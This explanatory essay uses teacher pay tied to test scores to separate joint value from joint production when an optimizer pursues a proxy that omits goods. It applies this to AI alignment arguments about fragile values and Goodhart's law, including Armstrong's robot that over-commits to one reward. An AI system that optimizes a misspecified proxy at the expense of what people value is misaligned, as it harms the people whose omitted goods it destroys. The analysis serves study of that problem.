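# Complementarity in preferences and complementarity in production when a proxy is optimized

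## Two claims about goods that go together

A proxy is a measured stand-in for something people want, such as test scores for education or gross domestic product for welfare. Every such proxy leaves something out, so the result of pursuing it depends on how the outcomes it includes relate to those it omits. Economists use "complementarity" for two different relations between such outcomes. People may value two goods jointly, so that having more of one is a poor replacement for the other. Or one process may yield both goods, so that making more of one also makes more of the other. Joint value makes a shortage of the omitted good more harmful, while joint production makes a shortage less likely. The difference matters whether the proxy is used to set teachers' pay or to train an AI system.

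*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) describes a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder and take more interest in how their pupils did. Critics expected them to drill the basic skills that standardized exams cover and give up on curiosity, creative thinking, and practice in speaking and writing.

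A critic of the scheme might say that skills and curiosity go together, meaning that a child who can pass any test but no longer wants to know anything has had a poor education, and that extra points do not make up for it. A supporter might use the same words to mean that a child who reads fluently finds more to wonder about, so lessons aimed at the test also increase curiosity. Both can be right, because the critic's claim is about what an education is worth and the supporter's is about what lessons do to children.

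Let m be the measured good, here the basic skills that the test covers, and let q be the unmeasured good, curiosity. The true value U(m, q) is how good an outcome is by the standards of the people concerned, counting both goods. The proxy is the objective that the school pursues, and it depends only on m. The feasible set contains every combination of m and q that the school's time, money and teaching methods allow. Proxy failure occurs when true value falls while the proxy keeps rising.

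*Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth's philosophical paper on when such failure happens, uses the same elements, taken from a 2020 model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. Neth distinguishes proxies that omit part of what people value from those that include everything but weigh it wrongly, and from those that track something people do not value for its own sake. The school case, as described above, involves only omission. Cheating is a separate problem. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who passed test answers to pupils in 1989. Cheating of this kind can raise scores without improving skills, so the fault lies in how m is measured and would remain even if nobody cared about q.

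### How true value changes as the measured good rises

When an optimizer adds to m, q usually changes as well. Treat q as a function of m along the path that the optimizer takes. The chain rule then gives the change in true value for each unit added to m:

dU/dm = U_m + U_q · (dq/dm)

The first term, U_m, is the gain in true value from one more unit of the measured good when q is held fixed. U_q is the corresponding gain from one more unit of the unmeasured good. The last factor, dq/dm, is the response rate, which is how much q changes for each unit the optimizer adds to m. Preferences determine the weights U_m and U_q, while production determines the sign and size of the response rate, at least once the optimizer has used up any slack resources.

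Suppose people want more of both goods, so that both weights are positive. If the response rate is zero or positive, true value rises with the proxy, whatever the exact weights. If the response rate is negative, the two goods are rivals in production, and true value falls when

−dq/dm > U_m / U_q.

The left side is the amount of q that the optimizer destroys in making one more unit of m. The right side is the amount of q that would just compensate a person for losing one unit of m, which Hicks and Allen (1934) call a marginal rate of substitution in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value. Part I*. Suppose half a unit of curiosity would just compensate parents for their children's loss of one unit of skill. A programme that destroys 0.3 units of curiosity for each unit of skill it adds then leaves the children better off, and one that destroys 0.8 leaves them worse off.

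A numerical example from Neth's paper illustrates the condition. True value is the sum m + q, so the threshold U_m/U_q is always 1. The feasible set contains the non-negative combinations with 2^m + 2^q ≤ 20. Start with three units of each, for a true value of 6, and suppose the optimizer leaves q alone until resources run out. At first the response rate is zero, and each added unit of m raises true value by one. Resources run out when m reaches about 3.58, with true value at 6.58. From there, q falls by 2^m/2^q units per unit of m. This rate starts at 1.5, already above the threshold, and rises to 19 as q approaches zero. The optimizer stops with m at about 4.25, no q left, and a true value of 4.25.

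The formula describes each step, so true value can fall at the last step and still end above where it started. Neth also considers a start with two units of each good. Along the same kind of path, true value rises from 4 to 6, then proxy failure sets in and it drops to 4.25, which is still slightly better than the start.

### Goods that people value jointly

In Neth's example, one unit of either good replaces one unit of the other, so the goods are not complementary in anyone's preferences. Economists took some time to define this kind of complementarity precisely.

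The older definition goes back to Edgeworth and Pareto. Two goods are complementary in their sense when more of one raises the marginal utility of the other, so that the cross-partial derivative U_mq is positive. A curious child, for instance, gets more out of learning to read than an incurious one. The definition is intuitive, but it depends on the scale that someone chooses for utility. Any set of numbers that gives better outcomes higher values represents the same preferences. Pareto knew this and did not draw the consequence, as Hicks and Allen (1934), in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value. Part II*, point out. Replace U by F(U), where F is any increasing function, and the cross-partial becomes

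F′(U) · U_mq + F″(U) · U_m · U_q.

F″ can have either sign, so the whole expression can too. If someone's utility is the product mq, the cross-partial is 1 and the goods count as complements. If utility is the logarithm of that product, the cross-partial is zero, and if it is −1/(mq), the cross-partial is negative. All three functions rank all pairs of positive amounts in the same order. Even the perfect substitutes in Neth's example count as complements by this test if utility is the square of their sum.

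Observing a consumer's purchases does not make the Edgeworth–Pareto definition testable. Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya, in *On Behavioral Complementarity and Its Implications*, cite an earlier result by two of them on finite records of what a consumer bought at which prices. If any utility function can account for such a record, so can one that satisfies the definition.

The cross-partial is meaningful once there is a reason to prefer one utility scale over the others. Paul Samuelson proposed two candidates in a 1974 essay on complementarity, which Chambers and colleagues summarize. One is money-metric utility, the income a person would need at fixed prices to be as well off as in the outcome under study. The other is the von Neumann–Morgenstern index, which is derived from a person's choices among gambles. Only the index's zero point and unit are arbitrary, and neither affects the sign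 of U_mq. But the sign then also depends on the person's attitude to risk. If it is positive, the person prefers an even chance of "much of both" or "little of both" to an even chance of "much skill, little curiosity" or the reverse. Someone may dislike the first gamble just because it is riskier, even if one good is a poor substitute for the other.

Hicks and Allen used the ratio U_m/U_q instead. A change of scale multiplies both weights by F′, which cancels, so the ratio is the same on every scale. As a person trades m for q while staying equally well off, m gets scarcer and the person asks for more q in return for each further unit of m. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage change in the proportion q/m divided by the percentage change in U_m/U_q during this trade. The higher σ is, the less the ratio rises for a given change in the proportion, and the more readily the goods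 replace each other. σ is infinite for perfect substitutes and zero for goods that are useful only in fixed proportions.

For questions about proxies, low σ is the better definition of preference complementarity. True value starts to fall when −dq/dm passes U_m/U_q, and σ governs how quickly that threshold moves as an optimizer shifts the balance from q to m. A standard function makes the dependence explicit. With equal weights on the two goods, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, or CES, is

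U(m, q) = (½·m^ρ + ½·q^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

Differentiating it gives U_m/U_q = (q/m)^(1/σ). The threshold is 1 when m equals q and falls below 1 when m exceeds q. In the second case, a lower σ makes it fall further.

This function has three familiar limits. As σ goes to infinity, ρ goes to 1 and U becomes the plain average of m and q. As σ goes to 1, ρ goes to 0. For small ρ, m^ρ is close to 1 + ρ·ln m, so the logarithm of U tends to the average of ln m and ln q, and U tends to the geometric mean √(mq). As σ goes to 0, ρ goes to minus infinity. The term for the smaller good then dominates the sum, and U tends to the minimum of m and q.

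The table applies these functions to Neth's feasible set. Every row has the same path and resources, and only the preferences differ.

| σ | True value | m = 3, q = 3 | m = 4.17, q = 1 | m = 4.25, q = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| infinite | average | 3 | 2.58 | 2.12 |
| 1 | geometric mean | 3 | 2.04 | 0 |
| ½ | harmonic mean | 3 | 1.61 | 0 |
| 0 | minimum | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Each entry is the number of units of each good, in equal amounts, that would be exactly as good as the outcome, so the rows can be compared without choosing a particular utility scale. Moving from the first outcome to the second is as bad as losing 0.42 units of each good under perfect substitutes, and as bad as losing two units of each under fixed proportions.

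Hicks and Allen would not have called low σ complementarity. On their definition, if there are only two goods, they are always substitutes to some degree, and complementarity needs at least a third good for the pair to displace. The textbook definition, which Chambers and colleagues study, allows two goods to be complements without a third. They are complements if a fall in the price of one raises purchases of the other. For a consumer with a fixed income, the geometric mean (the Cobb–Douglas case, σ = 1) is the dividing line, so CES goods count as complements when σ is below 1. With more than two goods, the textbook definition can give the wrong answer. In Samuelson's example of coffee, tea and sugar, cheaper tea draws people away from coffee. If they take more sugar in coffee than in tea, sugar purchases may fall, although sugar goes with both drinks.

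### Goods that one process yields together

Production complementarity concerns what it takes to make the goods. In the simplest case, one process produces both. Marshall calls this joint supply in *Principles of Economics* (1890), and his examples include beef and hides, and wheat and straw. A farmer who grows more wheat gets more straw whether or not anyone wants it, so dq/dm is positive. In the school, the corresponding claim is that reading lessons produce curious readers as well as fluent ones.

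The proportions in which goods are produced together are seldom fixed permanently. Marshall observes that if straw were worthless, farmers would try harder to grow wheat with more ear and less stalk. When foreign wool reached England, breeders developed sheep for heavy, early meat, even if the fleece became somewhat worse. A positive response rate measured under one set of incentives can therefore shrink once a producer has a reason to change the proportions.

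The other definition uses a cost function C(m, q). The goods are complementary if making more of one lowers the marginal cost of the other, so that the cross-partial C_mq is negative. Think of a teacher who gets nothing extra for curiosity but cares about it somewhat, and works on it until the marginal cost equals some fixed personal reward. If m rises, the teacher adjusts q to keep that equality, which gives

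dq/dm = −C_mq / C_qq.

When marginal costs are rising, C_qq is positive, so a negative cross-partial makes the response rate positive. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of workers with several tasks, the formula for optimal pay includes the cross-partials of the agent's cost function but not those of the employer's benefit function.

A negative cross-partial protects q less than joint output does. If an optimizer has a fixed budget and values only m, then dq/dm along the budget line equals −C_m/C_q. This is negative whenever both marginal costs are positive, whatever the sign of C_mq. The optimizer therefore supplies q only if doing so lets it produce more m from the same budget. That could happen in a school where curious pupils learn so much faster that time spent on curiosity raises test scores by more than the same time spent on drill. Otherwise, a school that cares only about scores will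 cut the time spent on curiosity, even if curiosity has become easier to foster.

### One word for two facts

Preference complementarity is a property of the function people use to value outcomes, while production complementarity concerns the set of outcomes they can have. In a diagram with m on one axis and q on the other, preference complementarity depends on how sharply the indifference curves bend. Production complementarity depends on the shape of the feasible set and the path an optimizer takes through it. Either can change without the other. For example, if parents come to value curiosity more, an hour of drill still has the same effect on a child. A new reading curriculum built around science projects may change that effect without changing the parents' values.

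The vocabulary hides the line. Marshall sets joint supply beside joint demand, his term for cases like hops and malt, which brewers need together to make ale. Beef and hides share an origin, hops and malt a destination, and he remarks that one can discuss both cases "almost in the same words". His joint demand is for the inputs to a product and not for separate objects of taste, but the parallel wording extends easily to tastes, and it makes an argument like this one sound reasonable:

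Skills and curiosity are complements, since neither is worth much without the other. More of one complement brings more of the other, so a school that raises skills will raise curiosity too.

The first sentence is about preferences and the second is about production. Even if each is true in its own sense, the conclusion does not follow. If the goods are rivals in the classroom, the first sentence is a reason to expect more harm from chasing scores.

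The argument is appealing partly because joint value does make goods move together in ordinary shopping. When printers get cheaper, people buy more printers and also more ink, because they want both. This link depends on the buyer pursuing true value. An optimizer that pursues a proxy has no such reason to obtain the second good, however much other people want it.

The same mistake can also run in the opposite direction. An official may find that reading lessons do make children more curious, conclude that skills and curiosity are complements, and warn that any loss of curiosity would ruin the value of the skills. But a finding about the effects of lessons doesn't show whether parents consider curiosity an essential part of education or a pleasant extra that a few more points would replace.

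## The case that jointly valued goods make proxy optimization dangerous

Some writers think that human values have several essential parts, and that losing any one of them would ruin the rest. The best-known statement of this view is *Value is Fragile*, a 2009 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk. He claims that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by a goal system that has inherited human values in reliable detail. He argues mainly from examples. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell later proved theorems about omitted goods.

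In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a powerful mind has nearly all human values but lacks boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time. In another, the mind wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether anything real lies behind them, so it feels that it has made discoveries and helped friends without doing either. A third mind makes real discoveries but has no conscious experience, so nobody enjoys them. Yudkowsky isn't sure this last case is possible. He claims only that more than one component of value is vital, not that every component is.

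The argument has two premises. The first is that a future lacking a good such as novelty is worth almost nothing, however well it does in other respects. The second is Yudkowsky's claim that valuable things appear because some goal system values them and works to create them. A mind without boredom would still explore to find better options, but it would stop once further search was no longer worthwhile and then repeat the best option it had found. The first premise concerns preferences, and the second concerns the response rate dq/dm.

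### How low substitutability has to be

Yudkowsky doesn't use elasticities, but the CES function gives his premise about worth a definite meaning. Suppose people value ten goods equally, and an optimizer supplies x units of nine of them and none of the tenth. If σ is above 1, true value is

0.9^(σ/(σ−1)) · x.

Losing one good in ten leaves 90% of the value if the goods are perfect substitutes, 81% if σ = 2, 31% if σ = 1.1, and nothing if σ is 1 or less. The claim that "almost nothing of worth" would remain therefore requires σ to be below 1 or very close to it, at least between the vital components and everything else.

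A value of exactly 1 gives only a weak version of the claim. With two goods and σ = 1, true value is √(mq). It is zero when q is zero, but a large enough m makes up for any smaller shortage: if q falls to a quarter of its former level, four times as much m restores the original value. When σ is below 1, true value has a ceiling. However large m becomes, it can't exceed

2^(σ/(1−σ)) · q,

which is 2q when σ = ½. The mind that replays one experience fills all the space it can reach with it, so the quantity of good experience is astronomical. Anyone who thinks that a little variety would do hardly anything to redeem such a future is committed to a σ below 1.

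### A school that trades curiosity for skills

To see what σ does along the way, consider a school where skills and curiosity are rivals. It starts with five units of each, and every further unit of skill costs half a unit of curiosity:

q = 7.5 − 0.5m.

The proxy counts only m, so the school keeps going until curiosity runs out at m = 15. True value peaks where the curiosity lost per unit of skill, 0.5, equals the threshold U_m/U_q, which is (q/m)^(1/σ) for the CES function. At that point

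q/m = 0.5^σ.

Substituting this into the equation for q gives the turning point:

m = 7.5 / (0.5 + 0.5^σ).

| σ | Peak of true value at | Back to starting value at | True value at m = 12 | True value at m = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | m = 5 | m = 5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| ½ | m = 6.2 | m = 7.5 | 2.7 | 0 |
| 1 | m = 7.5 | m = 10 | 4.2 | 0 |
| 2 | m = 10 | m = 13.9 | 5.5 | 3.75 |
| infinite | m = 15 | never | 6.75 | 7.5 |

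True value starts at 5 in every row, in the same units as in the earlier table.

Every row describes the same school, with the same scores and the same loss of curiosity. At m = 12, the proxy has risen by 140%. If parents regard skills and curiosity as perfect substitutes, the pupils are 35% better off. If σ is ½, they are slightly more than half as well off as when the school began. With perfect substitutes, proxy failure never happens, because gaining a unit of skill always makes up for losing half a unit of curiosity.

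We can learn little from the first steps about which row applies. After one extra unit of skill, the school has six units of skill and 4.5 of curiosity. True value is 5.14 if σ is ½ and 5.25 if the goods are perfect substitutes. An inspector who could measure both goods and ask parents how satisfied they were would find a small improvement in both cases. True value falls from the start only under fixed proportions, where σ is zero. A pilot can therefore succeed even if the same policy can do great harm when the school pursues it further.

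### Goods with too little weight

The school gives curiosity no weight, but a proxy may instead include everything people value and give some of it too little weight. The example of a household that sends an agent shopping shows how much underweighting matters when utility is logarithmic (σ = 1).

The household values good j with weight w_j, and the weights add up to 1. Its utility is the sum of w_j · ln x_j, where x_j is the amount of good j that the agent buys. The agent spends a share f_j of the budget on good j. Prices and the size of the budget only add a constant to utility, so the agent's choice affects only the sum of w_j · ln f_j. This sum is largest when each share equals the corresponding weight, so a good with a weight of one fifth should get a fifth of the budget.

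Now suppose the agent has the wrong weights, v_j, and spends according to them. The household loses

L = Σ w_j · ln(w_j / v_j).

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. (If the weights add up to a total other than 1, the loss is that total times the divergence.) As v_j goes to zero for any good the household values, the loss grows without limit. Overrating a good can cause just as large a loss, but only because it takes money from the others.

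A loss in utility units is hard to picture, but it converts easily into money. Spending by the wrong weights is exactly as bad as losing a share 1 − e^(−L) of the budget and spending the rest well. Take two equally important goods:

- If the agent spends 40% of the money on one of them instead of half, the mistake is like losing 2% of the budget.
- At 10%, it is like losing 40%.
- At 1%, it is like losing 80%.

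Small errors in the weights therefore cost very little, and near-omission costs a great deal.

"Without limit" is less alarming than it sounds when there are many goods. If the household values ten goods equally and the agent spends a thousandth of the budget on one of them instead of a tenth, the effect is like losing 31% of the budget. For the effect to match a 90% loss, spending on that good would have to fall to about four trillionths of the budget. The logarithmic household can cope when one good in ten is nearly neglected, but not when it is completely absent. The loss is larger when σ is lower. If every good has the same price and σ is ½, spending a thousandth of the budget on one good and dividing the rest equally is like losing 91% of the budget.

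### When going all in is the best policy

The school did no harm by pursuing only test scores when the goods were perfect substitutes. Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI alignment, reached a similar conclusion about Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once they optimize it hard. In *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019), he describes a robot on a row of three squares that can move one square per turn. Only one of the two end squares rewards the robot for each turn it spends there, and the robot can't find out which. It considers the left square 50.1% likely to be the rewarded one and the right square 49.9%.

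The robot's best policy is to go left and stay there forever, because going back and forth would waste turns on the middle square. This looks like a textbook case of Goodhart's law, since a tiny difference in probability makes the right square irrelevant. But Armstrong points out that even someone who cared only about the right square would accept the policy beforehand, if left and right were equally likely to turn out to be the more probable option. For the robot, the two rewards are perfect substitutes, because a turn on the left is always worth 0.501 and a turn on the right is always worth 0.499.

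Armstrong then makes returns diminish slightly. After n turns on a square, the next turn there pays 1/(log n + 1) instead of 1. The robot also weights later rewards less than earlier ones. It now keeps returning to both squares as long as it gives each possibility some probability, however small.

The diminishing returns in this example are mild. With natural logarithms, a turn still adds about an eighth of a unit after a thousand earlier turns on the same square. If the robot has spent a thousand turns on each side, σ between them is about 8, which makes them close substitutes. The cross-partial derivative is zero, so time on one side doesn't make time on the other more rewarding. Spending every turn on one side can therefore be a mistake even when the goods are close substitutes, but σ still determines how much is lost. Armstrong's robot example supports a weaker conclusion than Yudkowsky's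 essay does. It shows that the extreme policy isn't the best one, though that policy may be nearly as good.

Armstrong expects the difference to be large for human values. He considers a universe with twice as much friendship and no fun, or twice as much fun and no friendship, worse than one that has both. He thinks people fear Goodhart's law partly because they know their values have diminishing returns, while the models they reason with are linear.

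Diminishing returns help only if the optimizer accounts for the second good. A robot that gave "right" zero probability would stay on the left forever, however small the reward there became. Armstrong treats this kind of omission as a separate problem and probably the most important one to solve.

He also changes the rewards on the squares. In one version, the robot goes to a square worth 0.7 under the left-hand reward and 0.5 under the right-hand one, and stays there because the expected reward is 0.60 per turn, compared with 0.501 on the left square. In another, the robot chooses a square worth 1.5 under the left-hand reward and −0.1 under the right-hand one, even though it loses right-hand reward every turn. Returns are linear in both versions, so the difference in results comes entirely from production.

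### Inputs that need each other

People can suffer when one of two goods is missing even if they don't value both for their own sake. In *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, Kremer (1993) studies production processes in which one mistake can destroy most of a product's value. The title refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because the temperature on launch day made one kind, the O-rings, malfunction. He also notes that clothes with slight flaws sell at half price, and that a company with an excellent product can fail because of bad marketing.

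In Kremer's model, making a product takes n tasks. A worker's skill at a task is the average share of the product's maximum value that remains after the worker performs it. Expected output is proportional to all these shares multiplied together. A firm can't make up for low skill by hiring more workers, so two mediocre chefs can't replace a good one. Skill at one task also raises the value of skill at every other task, so firms with good workers gain most from hiring good workers for the remaining tasks.

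A proxy that leaves out one task can do a lot of damage in such a firm. Suppose each of ten tasks preserves 90% of the product's value, so together they preserve 0.9^10, or about 35%. A manager whose bonus depends on nine of the tasks moves effort away from the tenth. The nine rise to 100% and the tenth falls to 30%. The average over all ten rises from 90% to 93%, but the share of value the firm keeps falls from about 35% to 30%.

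Economists call such inputs complements in production, but the inputs lack the property that "production complementarity" refers to for a proxy, since doing nine tasks better doesn't get the tenth one done. The tasks resemble Marshall's hops and malt, not his beef and hides. If people care about the finished product, true value depends on m and q through a production function, and a low σ in that function has the same effect as a low σ in their tastes. Parents who want their children to become good engineers may care nothing for curiosity as such, but if engineering requires both skills and curiosity, they lose just as much when the school destroys curiosity.

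The cause still matters for finding a remedy. An engineer can raise σ in a factory by adding a backup generator to replace power from the grid, but no comparable device makes people content to repeat the same experience endlessly.

### How much of the damage comes from complementarity

The losses in Kremer's model are large partly because the model has increasing returns. Jones (2007), in *The Weak Link Theory of Economic Development*, compares a rich country whose workers never fail with a poor one whose workers succeed half the time at each task. With five tasks, Kremer's formula makes the rich country 32 times as productive. Jones objects that most of this gap comes from increasing returns, which the O-ring story doesn't require. If output is the geometric mean of the five success rates instead of their product, complete failure at any task still brings output to zero, but the rich country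 is only twice as productive.

Jones keeps the complementarity but drops the increasing returns. He uses a CES function with σ below 1, so output depends most on whatever a firm does worst. His example is a sock factory in China, which needs thread, knitting machines, healthy workers, electricity, export licences, security against theft, and buyers. Without an export licence, the socks may sit in a warehouse however well the machines run. Jones adds that rich countries have more ways around such problems, so any one of them is less likely to be ruinous there.

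His objection to Kremer also applies to a recent argument about the long-term future in *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought. The essay suggests that the value of a future may be the product of factors such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. A future of happy, free clones could then fall far short of the ideal because it would lack diversity. The essay compares this to a person whose life goes well in every way except for chronic pain or severe depression. That person's wellbeing may be closer to that of an average life than to that of the best lives.

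Forethought's toy model draws each factor at random between 0 and 1 and multiplies the factors to get the value of the future. With five factors, the average factor is 0.5, but the average value of the future is only about 0.03, and three quarters of futures fall below 0.034. In another example, six factors average 0.78, but their product is 0.021 because one of them is 0.03.

The geometric mean of those six factors is 0.53. The difference between 0.021 and 0.53 comes from the scale, not from complementarity, because the geometric mean ranks futures in the same order as the product and has the same σ of 1. Forethought measures value by the gambles people should accept, so a future has value 0.5 if it is as good as an even chance of the best feasible future, with extinction as the alternative. If a future scores 0.5 on each of five factors, where 1 is perfect, and value is the product, then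 a guarantee of that future is worth only as much as a 1-in-32 chance of perfection, with extinction otherwise. If value is the geometric mean, the guarantee is worth an even chance. Someone can believe that every factor is essential and still think it reckless to trade the guaranteed future for a 1-in-32 chance of perfection.

Low σ does produce a lopsided pattern of gains and losses, even without increasing returns. With ten equally weighted goods and σ = ½, an unlimited supply of one raises total value by only 11%, because the other nine limit the gain, while the complete loss of one reduces total value to zero. Economists have applied both effects to AI. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, define weak links by σ < 1 and argue that they restrain the growth that automation can bring. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that weak links may make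 the risks arrive sooner even as they delay the benefits, since damage to one link can do great harm overall. His example is a bad actor who uses an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology lab.

### Goods that can partly replace each other

Many goods have partial replacements, and for these it is an exaggeration to say that optimizing a proxy shatters value. A child who loses some curiosity about science may become more interested in music, and parents may accept a little less of both for much better reading. In the school example, a σ of 2 keeps true value above its starting level until m reaches 13.9, when nearly 90% of the curiosity has gone. If σ is above about 2.7, true value is higher than at the start even when no curiosity is left. Proxy failure still occurs at any finite σ, because the last units of curiosity become extremely valuable as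 they run out, but when σ is high it comes late and reverses only part of the gain.

Replaceability offers less protection when the proxy omits something very valuable. Suppose true value is m + 3q, so that skill and curiosity are perfect substitutes but a unit of curiosity is worth three units of skill. The school then does harm from the first step, because each unit of skill it gains costs it curiosity worth 1.5 units of skill. Forethought makes a similar point about moral views on which value simply adds up across places and resources, so that more of one good thing can make up for less of another. It argues that even on these views, a future of merely decent uses of resources would miss most of the possible value, because the best uses are probably so much better than typical ones. A large loss can come from either low σ or a large weight on the omitted good.

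How replaceable a good is also depends on how broadly one describes it. One novel can usually replace another in a school library, but arithmetic lessons are a poor replacement for all reading. Yudkowsky's examples (variety, contact with reality, consciousness) are whole categories, and evidence that people readily swap items within a category is weak evidence of what they would accept in exchange for the category itself. Replaceability also depends on how much of the good one has. Someone who sleeps eight hours may gladly trade one of them for an evening with friends, but would want far more in return for the last remaining hour. An estimate of σ describes the range of choices it came from, and a powerful optimizer may go well outside that range. However, this defence of the fragility view makes the view depend on judgements about futures that nobody has experienced.

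Some apparent losses may not be real. A reply to the online post *On the fragility of values* argues that people value hundreds of things only as means to something else, probably including autonomy, and that leaving one of these off a list of ultimate goals makes no difference. People who value autonomy for its own sake will disagree. The argument also holds only if the ends that autonomy serves are on the list, since otherwise an optimizer has no reason to preserve autonomy.

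The same reply challenges Yudkowsky's other premise, that valuable things appear only when some goal system works to create them. Its counterexample is carbon dioxide, which the modern world produces in large amounts although nobody is trying to maximize it. If curiosity, friendship or variety were by-products of what an optimizer pursues, people could regard them as irreplaceable and still have plenty of them.

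## The case that jointly produced goods make proxy optimization safe

As long as the response rate dq/dm isn't negative, parents who think skills are worthless without curiosity have no more to fear from a school that chases test scores than parents who hardly notice curiosity. The argument for safety therefore has to explain what determines the sign of the response rate. Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model derives it from the worker's effort costs.

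### A teacher with two tasks

The model has a principal, here a school board, and an agent, here a teacher. The teacher puts effort t₁ into basic skills and t₂ into curiosity. These efforts bring the board a benefit B(t₁, t₂) and cost the teacher C(t₁, t₂), both in money. In the simplest version, a unit of effort yields a unit of the good, so m = t₁ and q = t₂. The board can't observe effort. It sees only a test score,

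x = t₁ + error,

where the error is normally distributed with variance v. (The paper writes σ² for this variance, which has nothing to do with the elasticity of substitution.)

The board pays a fixed salary plus α for each point of the score. Holmstrom and Milgrom had shown in 1987 that a straight-line contract like this one is the best kind when the agent can adjust effort continuously while watching the results come in. Holmström (2018) gives the intuition in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*. A salesperson with a bonus for reaching a monthly target may push sales from one month into the next, but has no reason to do so under a constant commission.

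The teacher dislikes risk, and a wage that depends on luck is worth less than its average by ½·r·v·α², where r measures the teacher's risk aversion. Together, the board and the teacher get

B(t₁, t₂) − C(t₁, t₂) − ½·r·v·α².

The salary cancels out of this total because it only moves money between the board and the teacher. The board chooses α to maximize the total, knowing that the teacher will then choose whatever efforts suit the teacher.

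The two kinds of complementarity belong to separate functions, B and C. B determines how well skills replace curiosity for the board, and it represents true value if the board wants what pupils and parents want. The cross-partial C₁₂ determines whether work on skills makes work on curiosity harder or easier. Economists who write about multitask models usually mean this property of C when they call tasks substitutes or complements, as *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) explains. Holmstrom and Milgrom's wording can mislead, because they contrast complementarities in the agent's cost with complementarities in the "production function", by which they mean B, the function that describes what the principal values.

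### How the unpaid task responds

The teacher raises each effort until its marginal cost equals its marginal pay:

C₁ = α and C₂ = 0.

Despite the zero, the teacher still puts some effort into curiosity. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy working up to a point, so teachers do some of this work without a bonus and stop where a little more would become a burden.

When the board raises α, t₁ goes up, and t₂ has to change so that C₂ stays at zero. The response rate is therefore the same as for the earlier teacher with a fixed personal reward for curiosity:

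dt₂/dt₁ = −C₁₂/C₂₂.

Its sign depends only on C₁₂. B doesn't appear anywhere, since nobody pays the teacher for B.

The best pay rate follows from the same two conditions. One more unit of t₁ gives the board B₁ directly and B₂·(dt₂/dt₁) through curiosity. It costs the teacher α, and the accompanying change in t₂ costs nothing at the margin because C₂ is zero. If risk didn't matter, the board should therefore set α equal to B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂. With risk, the best rate is

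α = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + r·v·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

The numerator is the chain-rule expression U_m + U_q·(dq/dm), with B in place of U. The bracket in the denominator is how much α must rise to get one more unit of t₁. If the teacher responds weakly to pay, the board needs a steeper rate to get the same effort, and a steeper rate makes the teacher's pay depend more on luck.

The numerator is negative when B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂ exceeds B₁, which is the condition for proxy failure. The board would then do best to charge the teacher for high scores. But the teacher could then spoil the results on purpose. If doing so takes no effort, the board does best to offer no incentive at all, even when the test measures skills perfectly.

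### The same bonus with rival and complementary tasks

A simple cost function shows how much depends on C₁₂:

C = ½(t₁ − 5)² + ½(t₂ − 5)² + k(t₁ − 5)(t₂ − 5), with k between −1 and 1.

Without a bonus, the teacher supplies five units of each good. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are both 1 and C₁₂ is k, so the response rate is −k. If the teacher doesn't mind risk and the board values each unit of either good at 1, the best pay rate is 1 − k.

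| | k = 0.5 (rivals) | k = −0.5 (complements) |
|---|---|---|
| Change in curiosity per extra unit of skill | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Best pay rate | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Skill at that rate | 5.67 | 7 |
| Curiosity at that rate | 4.67 | 6 |
| Joint gain over no bonus | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| Joint gain if the board could reward both goods | 0.67 | 2 |

In the second column, the board pays 1.5 for a unit of skill that is worth only 1 in itself, because each unit brings half a unit of curiosity with it. In the first column, paying the full value of 1 would produce no joint gain. Skill would rise to 6.33 and curiosity would fall to 4.33, so the board's benefit and the teacher's cost would both go up by 0.67. Noise in the test lowers both rates but doesn't change their order. If r·v is 1, the rate is 0.29 in the first column and 0.86 in the second.

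With k = 0.5, the teacher moves along the line q = 7.5 − 0.5m, the same path as the school that traded curiosity for skills in the earlier example. With k = −0.5, the line is q = 2.5 + 0.5m. When skill reaches 12, curiosity is 1.5 on the first line and 8.5 on the second. Neglect is most harmful under fixed-proportions preferences, where true value is the smaller of the two amounts. With these same preferences on both lines, true value falls from 5 to 1.5 on the first and rises from 5 to 8.5 on the second.

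Some incentives are outside the board's control. An economics textbook on Saylor Academy's site considers an agent who receives all the benefits of one activity, which makes the incentive for it stronger than the employer wants. The agent then puts more effort into complementary activities and less into substitutes. If the other activities are substitutes, the employer should pay more for them, but this requires some way of measuring them.

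### How far complementary costs protect the unmeasured good

The teacher in the second column was already working on curiosity before the bonus. Now consider a teacher who finds it a chore, with costs

C = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + 3t₂ − ½t₁t₂.

C₁₂ is still −0.5, so work on skills makes work on curiosity easier. But the marginal cost of starting work on curiosity is 3 − ½t₁, which is positive until t₁ reaches 6. Until then, the teacher does no work on curiosity, and the response rate is zero instead of 0.5. Raising scores in this range does no harm, but it has no value to anyone who thinks skills are worthless without curiosity.

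C is the teacher's private cost, so it reflects both the technology of teaching and the teacher's tastes. A teacher may do more for curiosity when pupils read better because the lessons have become easier, or because teaching good readers is more fun. In the second case, the link between reading and curiosity depends on the teacher's enjoyment, and an optimizer without that taste might not produce it. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that no incentive pay is needed in the extreme case where the agent's preferences among efforts match the principal's exactly (B = −C).

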